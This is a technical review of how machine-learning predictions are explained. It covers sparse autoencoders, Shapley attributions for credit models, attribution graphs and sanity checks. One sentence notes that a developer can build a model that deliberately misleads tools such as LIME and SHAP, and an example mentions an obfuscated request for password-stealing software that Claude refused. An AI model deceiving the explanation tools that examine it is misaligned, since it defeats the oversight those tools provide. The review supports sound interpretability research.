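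Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. For each activation, their method searches step by step for the best latent activities, then re-estimates their strengths without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages latents with similar directions from being active together. It recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings.

On four small language and image models, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their activities had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure. The search adds computation to training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

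Better agreement doesn't settle how finely to divide concepts. When the dictionary for CLIP became four times larger, ordinary SAEs kept almost the same latent for golden retrievers. The new method instead had six related latents for details such as fur, tails and puppies, and neither division is obviously wrong.

### Do lost concepts come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one basic set of concepts after all. They assume that a model's representation of a text x is exactly

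f(x) = Az(x)

where the columns of A are the concepts' directions and at most K of the activities in z(x) are above zero. No combination of up to 2K directions may nearly cancel. If the concepts occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that meets the same requirements and is just as exact must use at least twice as many latents on some inputs.

A further theorem predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every concept will recover the most common concepts first and keep them as it grows. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree somewhere else. Similarly, M is useful only as long as A and B keep occurring together.

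This doesn't fully solve the problem of the fourth latent. The theorems compare only dictionaries without combinations that nearly cancel. This excludes any dictionary containing A, B and M, but ordinary SAE training has no such restriction.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's falsifiable predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't use sparsity.

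The theory also predicts that general concepts lost through splitting will return in large enough dictionaries. With 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all the tested inputs starting with "a". With 2,048, the closest latent missed most of those starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", each of which had its own latent. With 131,072, one latent again responded to nearly all the "a" inputs, alongside the narrower latents. When the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, the general latent didn't disappear. Some splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on active latents.

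These results are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. The 70% comes from small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common concepts, and it required latents to match only in the decoder. A large dictionary could have a stable core and still differ from run to run in its many rare latents. The number of concepts the theorem guarantees also grows more slowly than the dictionary. Under one plausible pattern of concept frequencies, a dictionary four times larger is sure to recover only about twice as many concepts. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on activations inside models that write text.

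### Columns are a convention too

Two analysts explaining the same credit model start from the same columns because the lender has fixed the list of inputs. But the lender could have recorded the same information differently, which would have changed the attributions even if every prediction had stayed the same.

Suppose a model adds 12 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk if they have high utilisation and have been late on both card and loan payments. It adds 5 points for a short credit history. The applicant has all of these problems, and the baseline applicant has none. One schema has a single yes-or-no column for being late on both kinds of payment, while another has a column for each kind. The Shapley values are:

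| | One late-payment column | Two late-payment columns |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 6 | 4 |
| Late payments | 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Short history | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The 12 points arise only when all the conditions hold, so the columns involved share them equally. Splitting one of those columns moves utilisation from joint first to last in the ranking. Adding the two late-payment attributions together gives 8, which doesn't match the original attribution.

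Re-encoding a column can move an entire attribution from one input to another. Suppose the predicted risk depends only on utilisation, and it rises by 10 points for the applicant whose utilisation doubled when the card company cut their limit. The baseline is the applicant's own earlier record. If the columns are utilisation and limit, utilisation gets all 10 points. If the columns are balance and limit, the model can calculate the same ratio from them, but the limit gets all 10 points because the balance hasn't changed. Both explanations account for the full increase, but the applicant would learn more from the second.

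The lender's columns still have an advantage over latents, because they are the model's actual inputs and anyone can check their values in the record. Researchers could get similar agreement by all using one published dictionary, such as one from Gemma Scope, but they would then share its missing and merged latents.

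## What does each kind of explanation leave out?

Completeness means only that the numbers in an explanation add up to the model's output, so a complete explanation can still leave out something the model uses. Coverage depends on whether the explanation has a unit for each thing the model uses, and no formula can supply a unit that nobody has listed.

### An exact sum over columns

Shapley values are complete by construction. Adding an applicant's columns one at a time always leads from the baseline to the actual prediction, so the steps sum to the difference between the two. This sum is exact for any model, including one that nobody understands.

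Suppose a lender's neural network uses three columns of bank account data: whether the applicant's salary payments have stopped, whether they have taken cash advances, and whether they have cancelled several subscriptions. One part of the network responds only when all three are true, and it then raises the predicted risk by 15 percentage points. In effect, that part detects job loss. Each column gets a Shapley value of 5 points. As in the loan example, these separate values don't show the interaction, and here they also leave out the concept of job loss.

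Shapley values depend only on a model's predictions, so they can't show the steps that produced those predictions. A network that had memorised particular cases could make the same predictions for this applicant and the comparison group. Its attributions would then be identical, even though its predictions for new applicants might be quite different.

Explanations based on named input variables also leave out causes that no column records. Two loan applicants might each have three late payments, one because of a hospital stay and the other because a bank mishandled a direct debit. If all their other columns match, they get the same prediction and the same explanation. The model doesn't use the hospital stay either, so omitting it isn't a gap in the explanation's coverage. But the applicant who was in hospital may well think the stay matters more than anything in the table.

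### An exact sum over tokens

The Shapley formula works just as well with a prompt's tokens as with a table's columns. Suppose a model rates how favourable a film review is. For the phrase "not bad", its rating is 0 with neither word present, −1 with only "not", −3 with only "bad", and +1 with both. Adding "not" changes the rating by −1 if it is added first and by +4 if it is added after "bad", so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Adding "bad" changes the rating by −3 or +2, so its value is −0.5. The two values sum to the full phrase's rating of +1, but they don't show that the words together express faint praise.

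The problem grows with the length of the prompt. When Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, it may have inferred the user's first language from slightly odd phrasing throughout. The token scores would then be small and spread across dozens of ordinary words. Even if they added up exactly to the model's preference for a Russian reply, a reader would still have to guess what those words had in common.

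Token scores have one advantage over explanations built from concepts. Everything the model does between the prompt and the answer affects the sum of the scores, including steps that researchers cannot describe. Methods that look inside the model give researchers more terms for describing what it does, but they can miss some of those steps.

### Predicting the output from concepts alone

One way to measure coverage is to discard everything except a chosen set of concepts and see how well the model still performs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, record how strongly each concept is present in an input and train a small network to turn those strengths back into activations. The rest of the original model then finishes the prediction. Their score is

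η = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

"On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks" scores a set of concepts by how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from those concepts alone. The paper calls this score completeness, but it is closer to coverage. It also divides the score among the concepts with Shapley values, which therefore add up exactly to the coverage of the whole set.

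Researchers tested the method on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the four were mostly negative and two mostly positive. When the researchers added five phrases typical of the most openly negative concept to the end of each test review, the model's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103.

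Four concepts could be enough because the model had only two possible answers, while a language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The score also compares both sets of predictions with the correct labels, not with each other, so if one set is wrong on 10% of reviews and the other on 11%, they could disagree on as many as 21%. Concepts can score high even if people can't understand them, and Yeh and colleagues point out that the model may then rely on things that are hard to explain.

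The score is useful partly because counting concepts can be misleading. Suppose a model looks at ten yes-or-no concepts, each equally likely to be present, and answers yes if an odd number of them are. Someone who knows nine of the ten can do no better than guess, so those nine concepts score 0, while all ten score 1. Yeh and colleagues use this kind of example to show that a list can include nearly all the important concepts and still not help predict the model's answer.

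### What a dictionary fails to rebuild

An SAE's reconstruction, x̂, differs from the actual activation, x, and none of its latents can account for the difference. Researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the fraction of variance explained, the measure used for NLAs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured it for public SAEs trained on two small Pythia models and found values between 0.063 and 0.217. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, report a similar figure for a larger model, as do Ameisen and colleagues for their cross-layer transcoders:

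| Model and dictionary | Active latents per token | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK (Li) | 32 | 6–7% |
| Pythia-70M, TopK (Li) | 16 | 10–17% |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU (Li) | varies | 17–22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SAE (Der and colleagues) | 128 | 16% |
| 18-layer research model, transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | 235 | 21.7% |

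The rows aren't strictly comparable because Der and colleagues divide by the total size of the activations instead of their variance, and transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't measure how much of a model's behavior a dictionary explains, so it doesn't show that these dictionaries explain about 80–90% of what the models do. Suppose an activation has two unrelated parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the smaller part affects the answer. A dictionary that rebuilds only the larger part has an FVU of 1% but loses everything relevant to the answer, while one that rebuilds only the smaller part has an FVU of 99% and predicts the answer perfectly.

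Small errors can substantially change a model's output. The replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's next token only about half the time, although its transcoder's average error was 11.5%. Errors in one layer change what the next layer receives, so they can build up. In 2024, Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4 at a single layer. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

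The damage can also be much smaller than the reconstruction error suggests. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the activation. They tested this on an image classifier and found that the actual output error was only about a quarter of this limit at one layer and a tenth at another. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the rest of the model. At the earlier layer, errors in different parts of the image also partly cancelled out.

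Kůr and colleagues also show that concept attributions can add up exactly to the wrong total. Suppose the classifier scores an image 8.0 for "dog", but only 7.2 when it uses the reconstructed activation. For common types of dictionary applied just before the model's final step, the attributions sum to exactly 7.2. They are complete for the reconstructed model, but they don't assign the remaining 0.8 of the original score to any concept.

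The reconstruction error can also change when a latent is switched off, so researchers can't safely set it aside. When Li switched off one latent in Pythia-70M, different latents became active at the next layer in 84% of cases. Li developed a method that predicted these changes with a typical error of 12%, compared with 74% for an ordinary attribution graph. Li then put the predicted latents back into the model, kept the reconstruction error as it was before the change, and measured the model's preference between two verb forms. The new method predicted the change in this preference less accurately than either the ordinary graph or an assumption of no change. Its predictions were off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the graph and 0.237 for assuming no change.

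This happened because the latents that switched on or off produced a larger change in the activation than the real one. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. Li's result covers only one task and one pair of layers, but it shows that explaining the latents more accurately can make the explanation of the output less accurate.

### Error nodes and graph scores

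Ameisen and colleagues add each transcoder error to their attribution graphs as an "error node", which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no label. A lender could similarly list 12 points as "other" in a refusal notice. The total would be exact, and the applicant could see how much the lender had failed to explain.

Error nodes sometimes hide what caused a model's behavior. In one example, a user writes in scrambled spelling and erratic capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the refusal latents. They suggest that the text differs too much from what the transcoder normally handles.

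Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and latents, averaged so that nodes with more influence on the output count for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four, because each step loses a fifth of what remains.

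The scores for one of their prompts follow much the same pattern:

| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Shorter paths probably explain much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. These scores are for individual prompts and don't show how well the method works in general.

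Discarding nodes to make a graph readable lowers its completeness score further if the discarded nodes count as errors. For one made-up acronym, the graph scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default settings, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Even these scores overstate completeness in one respect, because they count a latent as explained whether or not its label is right. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between people's labels and what latents represent to be another major source of error.

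### Attention patterns and inactive latents

An ordinary attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

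The gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for text after "(B)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three latents that seemed to mark the correct option, but only through a separate investigation. Shapley values over tokens would probably partly improve on this by giving some credit to "1945" and "World War II", since removing either would make the answer less certain, but they wouldn't show how the model connected the two.

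Attention is hard to add because it depends on pairs of latents. An attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, gives each pair of positions a score of the form

s = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ is the activation at the position that is looking, xⱼ is the activation at the position it might look at, and W is a matrix fixed by training. If we write each activation as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over every combination of a latent at i and a latent at j. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one useful combination might be "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". But with 235 active latents at each position, there are about 55,000 combinations for every head and every pair of positions.

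Researchers have started to close this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such combinations and adds them to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes software from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds attention nodes to graphs of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. But *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes reducing the many combinations to a small number of readable components.

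Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, or invents an answer, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" latents stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, researchers would have to search through tens of millions of inactive latents. Absences are much easier to handle in a table, where an applicant with no late payments has a zero in that column, and the zero gets an attribution like any other value.

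### Patterns in the error

Some of the reconstruction error comes from concepts that a larger dictionary would include, but some of it may not. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of SAEs for three open models and tried to predict each error from the activation itself:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

where B is a matrix fitted separately for each SAE. This simple formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. Larger dictionaries also mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones.

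They call whatever the formula can't predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents didn't change. The predictable part shrank, so the concepts that larger dictionaries pick up probably come from that part. This fits an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries get larger.

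The nonlinear part was also harder to interpret. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to label. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise. A better method for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part.

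It isn't clear how much of this reflects the language models. The nonlinear error depends partly on the SAE's own output, so the SAE may create some of it. If so, a different kind of dictionary might remove that part, though a larger one of the same kind probably wouldn't.

### Concepts without a latent

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. Training produces latents for whatever reduces the total error most, and a concept that rarely occurs contributes little to that total. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked at groups of related concepts, such as cities, foods and chemical elements, and found that how often a concept appeared in the text largely predicted whether a dictionary had a latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary.

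A concept can also be missing at the level of generality someone needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none because of splitting, which tended to increase with dictionary size. Enlarging the dictionary to reduce reconstruction error can therefore make this problem worse.

Some properties belong to a whole answer rather than to any particular word. Der and colleagues trained an SAE on activations averaged over each conversation turn and compared it with an ordinary SAE of the same size. In one answer, a chatbot claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE's included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle.

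Der and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the contrast. The latent may respond to puzzles that chatbots usually get wrong, whether or not this answer is wrong. The turn-averaged SAE also loses nearly all the detail about individual words. But a combined version had latents for incorrect answers and reconstructed single tokens almost as well as the ordinary SAE, with an error of 16.7% compared with 16.2%. It therefore seems that the model's activations contained the concept and that the ordinary SAE missed it because of how the researchers trained it.

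Other concepts may not fit on a single direction at all. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the models Mistral and Llama, for example for the days of the week. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with day k at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

If a model represents the days of the week as seven points evenly spaced around a circle, moving two days ahead means turning by about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday. An SAE could learn seven latents, one for each day, and reconstruct all seven points with zero error. But seven separate labels wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that the model can count days by turning around the circle, and the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal that anything was missing.

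## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

An explanation can have a unit for everything the model uses and still get the contributions wrong. With named variables, the main check is whether the attributions match the variables' effects on the model's output, because the variables are the model's actual inputs. An explanation built from discovered concepts needs three checks: whether the latents match what is in the activations, whether the labels match the latents, and whether the latents affect the model's behaviour in the way the explanation implies.

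### Changing a column and running the model again

The most direct check is to remove or change a column and see how the prediction changes. For the applicant with a 34% risk, the attributions were 13 points for utilisation and 11 for late payments. The model predicts 16% without utilisation, a fall of 18 points, and 18% without late payments, a fall of 16. The test confirms the order of the two columns, but each fall is 5 points larger than the attribution because removing either column also removes the whole 10-point interaction. The two falls add up to 34 points, while removing both columns at once lowers the prediction by 24, the sum of the attributions. A difference in size between a fall and an attribution therefore isn't evidence of a mistake.

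Like marginal filling-in, deletion produces applicants who could not exist, so a strange prediction may reflect the strange input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative from Hooker and colleagues, who retrain the model without the columns that seemed most important. This avoids unrealistic inputs but tests a different model. In the earlier lender example, the model used utilisation and ignored a column for cards at their limit, although the two columns always matched. A model retrained without utilisation would switch to the card column and predict just as well, so someone could wrongly conclude that utilisation had never mattered.

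### Testing explanation tools on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues from Stanford and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, tested explanation tools on credit models. They used real credit bureau records and 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above the 10% cut-off for refusal. Five companies and the research team produced nine sets of explanations. Each set listed the four columns most responsible for each refusal.

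In the nearest neighbour test, the researchers looked for another applicant with almost the same values in those four columns. If the model accepts this neighbour, something outside the four columns must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved the four columns in the applicant's favour and ran the model again. These are the average results for complex models, some with hundreds of columns:

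| Basis for choosing the four columns | Neighbours accepted | Change in predicted risk | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

Two other SHAP-based tools ranked the columns by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. They did worse, with up to 24% of neighbours accepted, probably because a large negative value belongs to a column that helped the applicant. Two of the three LIME versions also ignored the sign. But the best LIME result was 20% of neighbours accepted, against 6% for the worst of the tools that used positive SHAP values, so the ranking rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The weaker tools also performed well on simple models.

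Changing even the best tool's four columns seldom reversed a refusal, and the model still refused 85% of applicants. Many of them were far above the cut-off, and each column has little weight in a model with hundreds. The neighbours also resembled the applicants in more than those four columns, because someone with the same number of payments 60 days late will usually have a similar number 30 and 90 days late. The four columns can therefore identify the kind of applicant the model refuses, and so pass the first test, even when changing them doesn't reverse the refusal.

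Blattner and colleagues did not know the true reasons for the models' decisions, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with random or closely correlated columns. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis of the same project, concludes that some tools are reliable but none was best at every regulatory task. Lenders, consumer advocates and others still disagree about when the results are good enough.

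An accurate list of columns may also be a poor guide to repairing a model. In an earlier workshop paper, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tested recommendations to drop the columns that contributed most to differences between groups of applicants. The resulting models were not significantly fairer, and they predicted defaults less accurately. The remaining columns probably carried much of the same information. Automated searches for fairer models, which didn't start from an explanation, worked better.

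### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction and look for agreement. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which columns ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Hardly any compared the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

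Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven columns to predict how the COMPAS system had rated a defendant's risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the columns were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German loan dataset with 20 columns. It was stronger still for a news classifier in which every word was a variable. Most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

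The choice of units also seems to affect how closely methods agree. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and SHAP gave rankings with a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The methods differed as well as the units, so the units may not account for the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that having few, distinct columns helps people who explain predictions from tables.

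Two explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently and both be correct. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each late payment and 1 point for each recent inquiry, and an applicant has one late payment and five inquiries. The gradient, which measures the effect of one more unit, ranks late payments first, by 2 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's values ranks inquiries first, by 5 to 2. Someone deciding what to avoid next month needs the gradient, while someone asking what makes up the current score needs the product.

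Few people settle such conflicts by testing. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 practitioners how they dealt with disagreements they had met at work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no clear way to choose; and two used some measure of faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. That would make the choice easier, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Blattner and colleagues found that, on the credit models, the tools with good test results mostly listed similar columns, particularly after related columns were grouped. The tools with poor results also tended to fail in similar ways, so agreement alone would not have shown which tools to trust.

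A developer can also build a model that deliberately misleads tools such as LIME and SHAP.

### Why a correct attribution can leave the direction open

Even an attribution that nobody disputes may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose two models use only utilisation, and half of the reference group has 10% utilisation and half has 90%. Between the values in the table, the predicted risk follows a straight line:

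| Utilisation | Risk under model 1 | Risk under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 35% | 5% |

The average for the reference group is 20% under both models, so utilisation gets an attribution of +10 points under both. But paying off part of the balance would lower the applicant's risk under model 1 and raise it under model 2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each column, each column gets the attribution it would have had alone.

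Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two claims about the model near the applicant, for instance that risk rises with utilisation or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first claim, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second. Both refer to the worst case among all models for which the claim in question is true. The theorem is

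specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

The result holds only if the reference group includes values outside the neighbourhood that the claims are about, and if the range of possible models is wide enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can. Linear models are too restricted for this, and attributions usually describe them correctly. A lender's monotonic constraint would also exclude model 2, but it would not fully solve the problem, since the risk curve could still be either steep or flat around 50% utilisation with the same attribution of +10.

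The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative about the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a variable slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

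SHAP beat LIME in the tests on credit models, but this need not contradict the other study, because the two studies tested the tools on different questions. A Shapley value compares an applicant with a reference group, so it is suited to showing what sets refused applicants apart. LIME and gradients describe how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's, so they are suited to showing what a small change would do. A lender who wants to advise applicants needs to test a tool on the effects of small changes, even if it has already passed a test on what sets refused applicants apart.

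Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a column, one can try n random values of the column within a distance δ of the current one. If the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the column, and a change of ε is large enough to matter, the chance of detecting sensitivity is at least

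1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. Changing ten columns together requires about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. This is slow, but each run gives a fact about the model.

### Three links for a latent

Researchers can change a latent and rerun a language model in much the same way. The result is harder to interpret, because they also need evidence that the latent is a real part of the model's computation and that its label is right.

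| Link | Typical test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Latent to activation | Replace the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and see if the model still works | Whether the latents match the model's own concepts |
| Label to latent | Use the label to predict where the latent is active in new text | Whether the latent affects the output |
| Latent to behaviour | Change the latent and compare the model's outputs | Whether the label describes what changed |

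For example, a latent labelled "Russian speaker" might be active on exactly the right prompts and still have no effect on the language of the reply. Another might reliably switch replies to Russian but respond to Cyrillic letters, not to anything about the user. (Text from an NLA can also pass one test and fail another, since a description with false details may still reconstruct the activation well.)

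Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested all three links in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using a task that other researchers had already analysed in detail. In this task, GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Each sentence is defined by the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

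Knowing these concepts, the researchers could build a dictionary without an SAE. They computed the direction for "the answer is Mary" as

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

They found the directions for the repeated name and the order in the same way. Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any sentence. They used this dictionary of directions as a standard for judging SAEs.

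One test of the link from latents to activations replaced the activations in the relevant parts of the model with a dictionary's reconstructions. On sentences that repeat a name, the original model preferred the correct name to the repeated one by about 3.3 points on a logarithmic scale. A dictionary that preserved 3.0 of these points would score 0.91. A reverse test kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error, which should leave the model with no preference. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on sentences of this type did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

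The researchers tested behaviour by removing one latent and adding another to change the model's answer from Mary to another name. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it would with the real activation from the altered sentence. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because a latent for a whole combination of names and word order could otherwise pass the test by overwriting everything at once.

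The standard ReLU SAEs were much worse at these edits than the dictionary of known concepts, even when trained on the task's own sentences. They had passed the reconstruction test, so their latents contained the necessary information but didn't separate it well enough to change one fact at a time. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which use a separate calculation to decide which latents are active, did almost as well as the known concepts. Both did best when the researchers could pick whichever latents worked, whether or not the labels matched.

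Labels could also look good even when the reconstruction was poor. Many latents in the SAEs trained on web text closely matched a describable set of sentences, such as those containing a particular name. A researcher who looked only at these labels would have had little reason to suspect that the dictionary as a whole was inadequate for the task.

TopK did well partly because Makelov and colleagues knew that three facts defined each sentence, so they set the number of active latents to three. Nobody knows the equivalent number for an ordinary conversation. The sentences also followed fixed templates, and finding the right concepts for a new task takes a lot of work.

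### Random directions and random networks

A test is more convincing if a bad explanation would fail it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents.

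When all the concepts were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found only 3 of the 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in language, every type explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

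With so many directions in so few dimensions, there are many ways to combine 20 wrong ones and still approximate an activation fairly well. TopK succeeded in the easier case, so the failure isn't inevitable. Real dictionaries often reconstruct activations more accurately than these did, and the artificial concepts occurred independently, unlike real ones. But the experiment shows that explained variance can't establish that the latents are correct.

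Korznikov and colleagues also trained deliberately handicapped SAEs on real language models. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's did. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The paper reports these scores:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Handicapped SAEs |
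|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similar label scores are less surprising given that a label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder. The milder version isn't very random either, because a direction that started at right angles to a concept could move far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

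The editing result is more worrying, because edits depend on the decoder's directions. However, when Makelov and colleagues froze the decoder in the same way, edits on their task became significantly less accurate. Editing tests therefore seem able to detect random directions on some tasks but not others. Researchers who rely on such a test would benefit from also running it with a frozen decoder.

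Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations. The randomised models had learned nothing, yet the automatic labels for the SAE latents often scored about as well as those from trained models.

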